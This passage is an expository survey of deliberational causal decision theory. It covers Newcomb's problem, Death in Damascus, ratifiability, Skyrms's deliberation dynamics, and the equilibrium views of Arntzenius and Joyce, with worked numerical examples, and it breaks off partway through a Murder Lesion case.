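# Deliberational decision theory: Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce on choices that undermine themselves

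## What happens when choosing an act is evidence against it?

Deliberational decision theory, a part of the philosophy of rational choice, deals with decisions in which a person's expectations about what she will do bear on what she ought to do. Brian Skyrms, in papers of the 1980s and a 1990 book, modelled deciding as a gradual change in those expectations. Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that a rational person must be at the point where her expectations stop changing. James Joyce argued in 2012 that the orthodox causal theory of choice, properly applied, already leads to that point. Brad Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks both of them require too much, and that a person may rationally act on whatever she believes when her deliberation happens to stop. All four work within causal decision theory, and the problem they address appeared almost as soon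 as that theory did.

### Two ways to weigh an act

Causal decision theory (CDT) and its rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), both describe a person by her utilities, which are numbers for how much she wants each outcome, and her credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Both also divide the possibilities into states. A state is a way the world might be that her act cannot causally influence and that fixes what each act would bring about. Both theories value an act by a weighted average of its utilities across the states, but they disagree about the weights.

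In CDT the weight of a state is simply the person's credence in it. The result is the act's causal expected utility:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K)

The sum runs over all the states K, Cr(K) is her credence in K, and u(A & K) is the utility of doing A when K is the case. In EDT the weight is her credence in the state conditional on her doing A, and the result is the act's evidential expected utility:

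V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × u(A & K)

Roughly, V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn that she had done A, while U(A) measures how much good she can expect A to do. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction and introduced the letters in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Their formula for U used credences in conditionals of the form "if I did A, such-and-such would happen". The version above, which David Lewis and Skyrms developed, builds the causal facts into the states instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

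U and V usually rank acts the same way. The famous exception is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

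Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the problem through with a credence of 0.9 that the million is there if she takes one box, and 0.1 if she takes both. Counting a dollar as a unit of utility:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist reasons that the forecast has already been made, so her choice can't change what is in the box. Let m be her credence that the million is there. Then U(one box) is 1,000,000 × m and U(both boxes) is 1,000,000 × m + 1,000, so she takes both.

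The conflict can arise without a machine-like predictor, whenever an act is correlated with a good or bad state but does not cause it. For example, an underlying condition might both dispose people to a pleasant habit and make them ill, without the habit causing the illness. Giving up the habit would be good news, but it would not make anyone healthier. One-boxers reply that people who reason as they do end up richer. Causal theorists generally answer that Newcomb's problem is a peculiar set-up that rewards irrational choices.

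### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper also contained a story that makes trouble for CDT on its own terms. They took it from a play by Somerset Maugham, though versions go back at least to the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man buys a camel and flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks at the door the next day. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death says he wasn't, and that he had been surprised to see the man there because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo the next day.

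Gibbard and Harper then turn the story into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. He knows all this, and he also knows that tomorrow's entry is already written and that nothing he does now will change it.

Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the book be right with probability 0.9 whichever city he chooses. The two states are that the book names Aleppo and that it names Damascus. He survives in Aleppo only if the book names Damascus, so U(Aleppo) is 10 times his credence that it names Damascus. Likewise, U(Damascus) is 10 times his credence that it names Aleppo.

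Those credences depend on what he expects himself to do. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. The book names Aleppo with probability 0.9 if he goes there and 0.1 if he stays, so his credence that it names Aleppo should be 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8p. Putting that into the formula gives U(Aleppo) = 9 − 8p and U(Damascus) = 1 + 8p.

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that the book names Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
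|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 9 |

Suppose he starts out fairly sure that he will stay in Damascus, with p at 0.2. Aleppo then looks much better than Damascus, 7.4 to 2.6. But as he becomes more inclined to leave, p rises, and so does his credence that Death has an appointment in Aleppo. When p reaches 0.8, Damascus looks better by the same margin. If he now resolves to stay, p falls and Aleppo looks better again. This is an unstable problem, meaning that becoming confident of choosing any available act makes another act look better.

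EDT produces no such reversal here. The man's credence that he will survive is only 0.1 conditional on going to either city, so V is 1 for both cities at every value of p. The evidential theorist regards the two journeys as equally bad news and has no reason to prefer either.

Not every problem with a predictor behaves like this under CDT. In Newcomb's problem, with Huttegger's numbers, a chooser who is sure she will take one box has a credence of 0.9 in the million, so U is 900,000 for one box and 901,000 for both. If she becomes sure she will take both, her credence in the million drops to 0.1, and U drops to 100,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Both options are now worth less to her, but taking both is still worth exactly 1,000 more than taking one. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells prove in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that this margin is the same whatever the chooser's credences are. She can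 therefore decide to take both boxes and not change her mind on reflection.

### Acts that survive being chosen

In *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey, the main architect of EDT, called a decision ratifiable if the act it selects would still come out best by the credences the agent thinks she would have once she had finally decided on it. Taking both boxes meets this condition, but going to either city does not. Jeffrey added the condition to EDT so that evidential theorists could take both boxes without bringing in causation. He later conceded that it does not make EDT and CDT agree in every case. Joyce (2006) argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that the reasoning behind ratifiability, where it is valid, tacitly relies on CDT.

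Causal theorists adopted the idea in the 1980s and applied it with their own formula. On their version, an act is ratifiable if it still has maximal causal expected utility on the supposition that one has decided on it. If the man has decided on Aleppo, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.9, so U(Aleppo) is 1 and U(Damascus) is 9, and Aleppo is not ratifiable. If he has decided on Damascus, U(Damascus) is 1 and U(Aleppo) is 9, so Damascus is not ratifiable either. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable (101,000 against 100,000 for taking one), but taking one is not (900,000 against 901,000 for taking both).

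A rule to choose only ratifiable acts would therefore leave the man with no permissible act. If he can toss a coin, and the city named in Death's book cannot depend on how it lands, then tossing is ratifiable. Once he decides to toss, he thinks the book equally likely to name either city, so going to either city and tossing all have a U of 5, and tossing is tied for best. But we can easily imagine a Death who punishes coin-tossers by hunting them down wherever they go. Armendt is also wary of "solving" a decision problem by adding an option to it, and the worry seems right, because a man without a coin must still choose a city.

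In 2007 Andy Egan based a general objection to CDT on cases like this. When there are two options, Egan wrote, it is irrational to choose "the one that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". He argued that CDT sometimes requires this, because under CDT people choose what looks best while "holding fixed our initial views" about how the world is causally arranged. For the man in Damascus at p = 0.2, CDT favours Aleppo by a wide margin. But if he acts on that and sets out, he will be 90% sure that Death will be in Aleppo and that he would have lived by staying at home.

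Egan's own examples, Murder Lesion and the psychopath button, support the charge better than Damascus does. In Damascus, staying has the same defect as leaving, and Egan's principle condemns both. In his examples, he and the people he consulted found one option plainly irrational and the other plainly fine. Even so, the charge depends heavily on the word "initial". The formula for U doesn't specify whether to use the credences the man wakes up with or those he has after thinking about where he is likely to go. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any expected-utility rule has to specify what information its probabilities rest on. If the man may use his later credences, CDT need not recommend going to Aleppo on the basis of a belief he has since given up.

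### Can one have a credence about one's own choice?

That reply assumes that he has a value of p at all. An act credence is a person's credence that she will perform a given act. Some philosophers deny that a person can have act credences, or at least any that matter, about the acts she is still choosing among. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn gave the simplest argument for leaving an agent's credences about her own acts out of a model of her decision. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is that they will choose it, so these credences play no role in the decision. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, agrees and adds an argument from betting. Suppose a diner who prefers red wine to white is offered a bet that pays 10 if she orders red. She can buy the bet and order red, so she gains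 at any price below 10 and loses nothing at 10. If her credence is the rate at which she would bet, her credence that she will order red must be 1. Levi also holds that an option one is certain not to take is no longer open. Red is then her only option, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi gives up credences about one's own acts to avoid this result.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that the diner's willingness to buy the bet and order red does not show what she would pay for the bet on its own. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but not want to accelerate if he is unsure that he will swerve. Levi replies that a deliberating agent controls both acts, so there is no room for such doubt. If she is considering the bet on its own, he says, she is no longer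 deliberating about the wine.

Levi may well be right about that, but it doesn't support his conclusion as strongly as he needs. The exchange shows, as Rabinowicz concludes, that bets are a poor way to measure act credences, because offering the bet changes the credence it was meant to measure. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if someone had promised him a million dollars for doing so. This doesn't show that he has no credence about falling asleep. Hájek also questions the rest of Levi's argument. A rational diner need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet have worked out which choice is rational, and being sure that she will order the red does not make her unable to order the white.

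Forecasting one's own choice can still seem to treat it as something that merely happens. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, answers that a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. When she settles on the red wine, she comes to believe she will order it, and that belief helps cause her to do so. She doesn't need to infer it from what she has ordered before. In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), deciding also gives a person a view of her future, but that view rests on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

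Part of this dispute is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that Levi's slogan is true if a credence is by definition measured with bets, as in Frank Ramsey's account, but false under a trivial extension of Ramsey's model. It also concludes that Joyce and his opponents are closer than they sound once they agree on how to use the words "prediction" and "intention".

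Spohn's point about usefulness is harder to answer, and Death in Damascus matters here. Joyce is right that the formula for U contains credences in states and no act credences. In this problem, though, the man's credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8p, so any definite credence about the book fixes his act credence p. If the first is 0.74, for example, p is 0.8. Without p he has no credence about the book, and Hájek observes that CDT then cannot assign a utility to either city. Rabinowicz adds that act credences help explain why a person in this position wavers.

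Levi sees the connection and draws the opposite conclusion. He says that Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure in this respect, is not a proper decision problem, because the probabilities in its description would commit the chooser to probabilities for her own acts. By the same reasoning, the man in Damascus would have no decision to make, even though he can buy a camel and has a night to think it over. This position is consistent but hard to accept, and the deliberational theorists reject it. In Skyrms's model, the man has a value of p from the start, and it changes as he deliberates.

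## How does Skyrms model a decision as a change of credences?

Skyrms began with the case of a "mean demon" in his 1982 paper *Causal Decision Theory*. Armendt notes that the demon's victim faces a problem of the same form as Death in Damascus. According to Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993), Skyrms set out in that paper to compare how people would deliberate under EDT and under CDT. He presented the full model in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), where he applied it mainly to games and included an appendix on running it on a personal computer.

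### One round of deliberation

In the original Death in Damascus, the two cities are so alike that p = 0.5 is the obvious place for deliberation to stop. The model is easier to follow when the cities differ. Armendt, citing Reed Richter, suggests adding an incentive against travel, so suppose every outcome of staying in Damascus is worth 1 more. Surviving there is then worth 11 and dying there 1. With p again his credence that he will go to Aleppo, U(Aleppo) is still 9 − 8p, but U(Damascus) rises to 2 + 8p.

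Skyrms calls the man's act credences at any moment his state of indecision. Suppose they are 0.2 for Aleppo and 0.8 for Damascus. He first works out the utilities, which are 7.4 for Aleppo and 3.6 for Damascus. Next he averages them, weighting each by his credence that he will do that act:

status quo = 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 4.36

The status quo is the utility he currently expects, given how likely he thinks he is to go to each city. Aleppo is better than that and Damascus is worse, so he raises his credence that he will go to Aleppo, say from 0.2 to 0.387. This raises his credence that the book names Aleppo from 0.26 to 0.41. When he recalculates, Aleppo has a utility of 5.9 and Damascus 5.1. Aleppo still looks better, but by 0.8 instead of 3.8. He then starts another round.

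He doesn't leave for Aleppo as soon as leaving looks better, because the figure of 7.4 depends on his being fairly sure that he will stay, and he can't remain sure of that once he notices that leaving looks better. Skyrms says that in simple decisions one calculates expected utility and maximises it. But sometimes the calculation itself yields relevant information, and then a deliberator should take it into account and calculate again, unless that would take too much time or effort. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, says more exactly that a deliberator would be incoherent to stop deliberating if she believes that calculating may give her relevant information and assigns any positive probability to ending up with a different decision.

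Skyrms connects this with a theorem of I. J. Good, which says that a person who can learn something for free before choosing never expects to do worse by learning it. The theorem supports the model only indirectly, because it concerns someone whose present credence is an average of the credences she might come to have. Once the man has done the sum at p = 0.2, he can tell which way p is about to move, so his present credence is not such an average. Skyrms admits that how to model this sort of learning is "a delicate question", because the new information comes from computation rather than perception.

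### How far to move

Skyrms allows any rule for changing the act credences that seeks the good. Such a rule raises the credence only of acts that are better than the status quo, and if there are any such acts, it raises their total credence. Huttegger explains that this is reasonable because the deliberator treats an act's current utility as her best estimate of its utility at the end of deliberation. Since it is only an estimate, she has reason to move by degrees. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that she must not cut an act's credence straight to zero just because the act is currently worse than the status quo, since that would remove from consideration an act that might look better later.

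Skyrms concentrates on two rules. John Nash used a version of the Nash rule to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Write p(A) for the credence that one will do act A and p′(A) for that credence after the next round. Let c(A) be the amount by which U(A) exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it does not exceed it. Then:

p′(A) = (k × p(A) + c(A)) / (k + sum of c over all the acts)

The positive number k measures caution, and a larger k means smaller steps. When p = 0.2, c is 3.04 for Aleppo and 0 for Damascus. With k = 10, p becomes (2 + 3.04) / 13.04, which is 0.387. With k = 1, it becomes (0.2 + 3.04) / 4.04, which is 0.802.

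The multiplicative rule, which Skyrms calls the Darwin dynamics, comes from evolutionary game theory, where a type that does better than average becomes more common:

p′(A) = p(A) × U(A) / status quo

All utilities must be positive for this to make sense. From p = 0.2 it gives 0.2 × 7.4 / 4.36, or 0.339.

| Round | Nash rule, k = 10 | Nash rule, k = 1 | Multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
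| 1 | 0.387 | 0.802 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.141 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.831 | 0.428 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.435 |

The two acts are equally good when 9 − 8p = 2 + 8p, so p = 7/16, or 0.4375. Both then have a utility of 5.5. The cautious Nash deliberator and the multiplicative one converge to this value. The incautious one overshoots it every time and ends up alternating between about 0.13 and 0.83. With k = 2 the man would still overshoot, to 0.683 and then back to 0.292, but his swings would shrink.

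The effect of k depends on the scale of the utilities. If we multiplied every utility by 10, k = 10 would produce the same wild swings as k = 1 does here. The multiplicative rule depends instead on where we set the zero of the utilities, so adding 10 to every utility would cut its first step from 0.139 to 0.042. Neither change affects which act CDT ranks higher. So the path of deliberation reflects choices by the modeller that the man's preferences do not settle.

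The rules also differ when the man is certain of an act. Suppose he is sure he will go to Aleppo, so p = 1. Aleppo is then worth 1 and Damascus 10. Under the Nash rule with k = 10, his credence in Aleppo immediately drops to 10/19, about 0.53. Under the multiplicative rule it stays at 1, because his credence in Damascus is 0 and multiplying 0 by anything gives 0. Certainty of any act is therefore a fixed point of this rule, however bad the act looks. Strictly speaking, the rule does not seek the good in such a state, because it does not raise the credence of an act that is better than the status quo.

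Pacuit relays a defence of this feature: someone certain of what he will do needn't deliberate, and someone certain that he won't do an act should ignore it. That may be so, but the slightest doubt is enough to move him away from that certainty. If his credence in Damascus starts at 0.001, it rises to 0.010, 0.084 and 0.338 in the next three rounds.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, deliberation leads towards certainty of taking both boxes, because the expected utility of doing so is always 1,000 higher than that of taking one. The speed depends on the rule. Using the earlier figures in dollars, a chooser whose credence in taking both boxes starts at 0.5 moves to 0.99 in one round of the Nash rule with k = 10, but only to 0.5005 under the multiplicative rule.

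### Why an equilibrium exists

A deliberational equilibrium is a set of credences about acts and states that another round of deliberation would leave unchanged. Skyrms showed that at least one exists if the rule seeks the good and the credences in states depend continuously on the act credences. He also showed that all rules that seek the good have the same equilibria.

With two acts, the reason is easy to see. At p = 0, Aleppo is better by 7, and at p = 1, Damascus is better by 9. The difference changes continuously with p, so it must be zero somewhere in between. If it could jump, it might never be zero. Suppose the man's credence that the book names Aleppo were 0.9 whenever p was at least one half, and 0.1 otherwise. Damascus would then look better at every p from one half upwards, and Aleppo at every lower p, so his deliberation could not settle at any p.

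For any number of acts, the proof can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Two credences that add up to 1 correspond to a point on a line segment, three to a point in a triangle, and so on. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous function from such a figure to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A round of the Nash rule is such a function, so it leaves at least one state of indecision unchanged.

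If the Nash rule leaves a state unchanged, no act in that state is better than the status quo. The value of the status quo is an average of the acts' values, weighted by their credences, so at least one act with positive credence is no better than the status quo. If some other act were better, the Nash rule would lower the first act's credence, and the state would change. Other rules that seek the good also leave the state unchanged, because they can raise an act's credence only if it is better than the status quo. Since the credences must add up to 1, these rules can't lower any credence without raising another.

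At equilibrium, every act with positive credence is equally good, and no other act is better. The deliberator has decided on an act if it has all the credence, but if several acts share the credence, as at p = 7/16, she has not decided on any of them. Harper interprets such an undecided state as a "default mixed act", in which the credences are the best estimate of what she would do if she had to choose at that moment.

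Where the equilibrium lies depends on how the man revises his credences about the book. So far he has held fixed the book's reliability given each choice, 0.9, which is the usual method. Joyce describes an alternative in which he holds fixed how likely he is to make each choice given what the book says. At p = 0.2 he thinks he has a 69% chance of going to Aleppo if the book names it, and a 3% chance if it doesn't. The acts are still equally good when his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.45, but if those percentages stay fixed, p is then 0.326 instead of 0.4375. Joyce leans towards the alternative for a similar case, but admits he has no principled argument against the usual method. The usual method seems to suit Death in Damascus better, because the book's reliability given each choice is part of the story.

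### Why deliberation may never get there

A deliberator may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. The incautious man in the table has an equilibrium at 7/16 and would stay there if he started there, but he never reaches it from 0.2. Armendt points out that this happens only because he moves in jumps. If p changes continuously, he must pass through 7/16 to get from one side of it to the other, and any rule that seeks the good will make him stop there.

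A man whose credences change in jumps will still settle down if the jumps get smaller in a suitable way. In 1991 Skyrms proposed a rule that treats each round of deliberation as a trial and counts how often each act has come out best. After N rounds in a problem with two acts, the credence in an act that has come out best n times is (n + 1) / (N + 2). For the man in Damascus, the credence starts at 0.5 and then goes to 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429 and so on. Each round counts for less as the number of rounds grows, and the swings around 7/16 die away.

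With three or more acts there is more room to go wrong, because the credences can circle an equilibrium without passing through it. Suppose there are three doors in a ring, and a perfect predictor has forecast which one you will open. The predictor has put 1 unit of utility behind that door, 2 behind the next door round and nothing behind the remaining one. If your credences in opening the doors are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

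U(door 1) = p₁ + 2p₃

U(door 2) = p₂ + 2p₁

U(door 3) = p₃ + 2p₂

The only equilibrium, where no door beats the status quo, is a credence of 1/3 in each door. If deliberation starts at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and follows the multiplicative rule, door 2 becomes the favourite and peaks at about 0.45, then door 3 takes over and peaks at about 0.55, and then door 1 leads again. The swings keep growing. The status quo here is always 1, so the rule multiplies each credence by the utility of its door. The three utilities always add up to 3, so their product is below 1 unless they are all equal. The product of the three credences therefore falls in every round. Since that product is greatest when each credence is 1/3, deliberation can only lead away from the equilibrium.

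Changing the credences continuously doesn't solve this problem. In the continuous version of the multiplicative rule, the product of the credences stays constant, so they circle the equilibrium forever. Raising the larger prize from 2 to 2.1 makes them spiral in to the equilibrium, and lowering it to 1.9 makes them spiral outwards. Mathematicians call a system structurally unstable when tiny changes to it can qualitatively change its behaviour. Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, argue that where this happens, the decision problem does not determine certain qualitative features of rational deliberation. They use this point to challenge Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden's argument against CDT.

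### Two deliberators at once

In a game, the uncertain state of the world is what the other players will do, and they are deliberating too. Skyrms supposes that all the players know each other's starting credences and rules, know that they all know this, and so on. Each can then go through the others' calculations as well as her own and adopt the results of theirs as her new credences about what they will do. He calls this updating by emulation.

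A Nash equilibrium is a combination of acts, pure or mixed, in which each player's act is a best reply to the others'. Skyrms considered players who start from common priors, use rules that seek the good and update by emulation, where all of this is common knowledge. He proved that they are jointly at a deliberational equilibrium exactly when their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium. At a deliberational equilibrium, no act is better than a player's status quo, given her credences about the others. Emulation makes those credences match the others' own states of indecision, so her state is a best reply to theirs. The probabilities in a mixed act are the players' beliefs about what they will do, so players don't need to randomize.

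Harper illustrates the process with an empty threat. One player can comply or defy, and the other can punish defiance or back down. Compliance gives the first player 0.5 and the second 1. If the first defies, punishment gives both of them 0, while backing down gives the first 1 and the second 0.5. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which the first complies because the second would punish, and another in which the first defies because the second will back down. If both players start at 0.5 and use the multiplicative rule, after six rounds the credence in defiance is 0.895 and in backing down 0.982. Harper reports that deliberation ends with defiance and backing down from any start that doesn't make punishment certain. This counts in the model's favour, since the player who made the threat would only lose by carrying it out.

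The theorem needs strong assumptions about what the players know, and emulation is an unusual way to learn. In Damascus, the man's beliefs about the book change because he treats his own choice as evidence, while his conditional credences stay fixed. Harper tried to describe emulation in the same way, using two successive rounds of the threat game. The first player's credence that the other will back down, conditional on her own defiance, came out at 1.2, which is impossible. The players must therefore form their credences about each other by working through each other's calculations, not by treating their own acts as evidence of what the others will do.

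Harper's most serious objection concerns where deliberation starts. In another game, the first player can stop and take 0.6, or go left or right. If she goes left or right, the second player must guess which way she went, and does better if he guesses correctly. Going left gives her 1 if he guesses correctly and 0 if he doesn't. Going right gives her 0.2 if he guesses correctly and 0.8 if he doesn't. Suppose that both begin with equal credences in all the options. Left and right are then worth 0.5 each to her, less than the 0.6 from stopping, so she moves towards stopping. Her credences in left and right stay equal, so he has no reason to favour either guess. They end in a Nash equilibrium in which she stops.

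Harper argues that rational players would do better. She would never go right if she expected him to infer that she had, since she would get only 0.2. If she doesn't stop, he should conclude that she has gone left and guess left, which gives her 1. Skyrms's 1991 rule leads to the same disappointing result from the same start. Harper infers that the model must restrict the credences that rational players may start with. But players would have to find those credences by reasoning about what a rational opponent would do, and the dynamics was supposed to explain how they arrive at such expectations.

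## Must a rational person reach equilibrium before acting?

Skyrms's model shows how a person might reach an equilibrium by deliberating, but it leaves open whether she does anything wrong by acting before she gets there. Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2008), argues that she does. He starts from the maxim that anyone who can predict that she will regret her decision is not fully rational, which he names after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing.

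### Regret and evidence

Arntzenius makes the maxim more precise with a principle he calls Desire Reflection. It requires that how much a person wants something now equal the average of how much she might want it later, weighted by her credences. If she thinks it equally likely that she will value a trip at 4 or at 10, she should value it at 7 now. Arntzenius relies only on Weak Desire Reflection, which requires that merely updating on new evidence never produce a violation of Desire Reflection.

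His main argument for it concerns a friend who shares your initial beliefs and your utilities. The friend learns something he isn't allowed to tell you, but he can give you advice. Surely you should take it. You should trust your future self in the same way if she differs from you only in having learned more.

Arntzenius holds that EDT violates even the weak principle. In his small version of Newcomb's problem, Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a 90% reliable predictor forecast that she would take A alone, and nothing otherwise. V is 9 for A alone and 2 for both. Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone acts on it, she sees what is in the boxes, but by then she is no longer certain what she typed. If A is empty, V is 0 for A alone and 1 for both. If A holds $10, the values are 10 and 11. So before she looks, Mary prefers taking A alone,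 although she knows that whatever she sees, she will then prefer taking both.

This happens because V depends on credences conditional on acts, and the average of the conditional credences Mary might come to have need not equal her current one. U depends only on unconditional credences, whose expected future values must equal their current values as long as she expects to update rationally. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that A holds the $10. She then expects that after looking she will, on average, value A alone at 5 and both at 6, which are also the values of U before she looks.

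Arntzenius argues that we can still evaluate Mary's acts after she has typed her choice, because she still has credences and utilities, so the formula for V still applies. He adds that in some similar cases the evidence arrives before the act.

### Psycho Johnny

CDT passes this test, but Arntzenius thinks it breaks Piaf's maxim in another way. His example, adapted from Egan's psychopath button, is Psycho Johnny. Johnny can push a button that would kill all psychos, which he would like to do unless he is one himself. Pushing is worth −100 to him if he is a psycho and 10 if he isn't, and not pushing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psycho is 0.01. That credence would be 0.9 if he were sure he would push, and 0 if he were sure he wouldn't.

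At first, U(push) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so pushing looks better. Once Johnny is sure he will push, U(push) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. (Arntzenius prints −80, a slip that does not affect his argument.) If he instead becomes sure that he won't push, U(push) is 10. He will regret either decision as soon as he makes it.

Yet Johnny satisfies Weak Desire Reflection. His initial credences imply a credence of 1/90 that he will push, so he gives 1/90 to ending up valuing pushing at −89 and 89/90 to ending up valuing it at 10. The weighted average is 8.9, which is what pushing is worth to him now. Plommer (2015) also notes in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius uses regret in two ways. The story of the friend supports Weak Desire Reflection, but the complaint about Johnny requires a stronger principle.

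Arntzenius's remedy is for Johnny to deliberate as Skyrms describes. Pushing and not pushing tie when Johnny's credence that he is a psycho is 1/11 and his credence that he will push is 10/99. Arntzenius gives these credences as 9/110 and 10/110, but they don't fit the utilities Arntzenius uses. With those credences, U(push) would be 1, so Johnny would still have reason to become more confident that he will push.

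In deliberational decision theory, as Arntzenius defines it, a rational person's credences are in equilibrium at the end of her deliberation. Deliberational CDT, the version he favours, adds that her updating rule must seek the good, with acts valued by U. He then drops the assumption that she actually deliberates this way. An ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences, so she must always be in equilibrium. For Arntzenius, the model of deliberation is only a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists.

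At equilibrium, Johnny is about 10% confident that he will push, so it is unclear what he has decided. Arntzenius calls it a mixed decision, and tentatively says that making a mixed decision just is having certain credences in one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. He doesn't mean that Johnny uses a chance device. People rarely have one, and a device that Johnny could set to any probability would give him infinitely many new acts to choose from. On this view, decision theory evaluates Johnny's credences, and he can't use it to find out whether pushing is rational. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, "to say the least". It is also a considerable drawback, because Johnny wanted to know whether to push.

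Some problems have several equilibria. Suppose a perfect predictor has put a prize worth 10 behind the left door if it predicted that you would open that door, or a prize worth 5 behind the right door if it predicted that you would open the right. You are in equilibrium if you are certain that you will open the left door, if you are certain that you will open the right, or if your credence that you will open the left is 1/3, which gives each door an expected utility of 3.33. If you start with a credence below 1/3 in opening the left door, deliberation will lead you to the right door and the smaller prize. To avoid such results, Arntzenius adds the condition that an ideally rational person is in an equilibrium whose utility is at least as high as that of any other. Here, that means being certain of opening the left door.

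The rider fits awkwardly with CDT. If you are certain you will open the right door, you are also certain there is nothing behind the left one, so you have no causal reason to prefer it. Under the rider you are still irrational, because you would expect a better outcome if you had different beliefs about the prize, even though you can't affect where it is.

Wolfgang Schwarz raised a different problem on his blog. Suppose that Death predicts the man's journey correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will strike the man down at once if he ends up unsure where he is going. It seems he should settle on one city, which gives him a 40% chance of surviving. But being certain of either city is not an equilibrium, since the other city then looks better. Arntzenius excludes predictors whose behaviour depends discontinuously on a person's credences, on the grounds that no physical system could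 work that way, but this case can be made continuous. Suppose the chance that the sister strikes rises smoothly with the man's uncertainty and reaches 100% when his credence in each city is 0.5. Then the only equilibrium is a credence of 0.5 in each city, at which he is certain to die.

### What is a mixed decision worth?

Plommer's main objection is that a mixed decision need not be worth the average of the options it mixes. At Johnny's equilibrium, pushing and not pushing are both worth 0, but it doesn't follow that a mixture of them is worth 0. In Plommer's analogy, an animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. A $100 bet on Tim's species is fair whichever way you bet. But suppose you have to bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. You are certain to lose, because brothers are the same species.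 Averaging the values of the two bets would be correct only if Tom's species were independent of Tim's.

Many unstable problems share this feature. In one of Plommer's examples, a game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresaw you would not open, and you get an extra $10 for opening box A. At equilibrium, your credence that you will open A is 11/20, and you value each box at $55. But if the host foresees which box you open, you will never find the $100. Deciding to mix then gives you only an 11/20 chance of $10, which is worth $5.50. Once you had decided to mix, you would prefer to open either box outright. By the same reasoning, Johnny's mixture is worth about −9, since in 90% of the cases in which he pushes he is a psycho. Averaging the values of the acts gives the right answer if the predictor foresees only their probabilities and not which act you perform.

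Joyce (2009) had already warned that mixed acts are not ratifiable without special assumptions. Plommer accepts that the objection does not affect the equilibrium credences. If a mixed decision consists only of credences, as Arntzenius says, there is no additional act whose value he could get wrong. But then Johnny has not escaped regret. Eventually he must either push or not push, and if he notices his hand moving towards the button, he will become more confident that he is a psycho and want to stop.

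### Joyce and the duty to use free information

Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), arrives at equilibrium without requiring people to avoid regret. He works through a version of Egan's Murder Lesion in which you are aiming a gun at Alfred, a despot, and deciding whether to shoot. One person in five has a brain lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, but they always miss. Of those without it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit. Killing Alfred is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because he would retaliate against the country, and refraining is worth 0.

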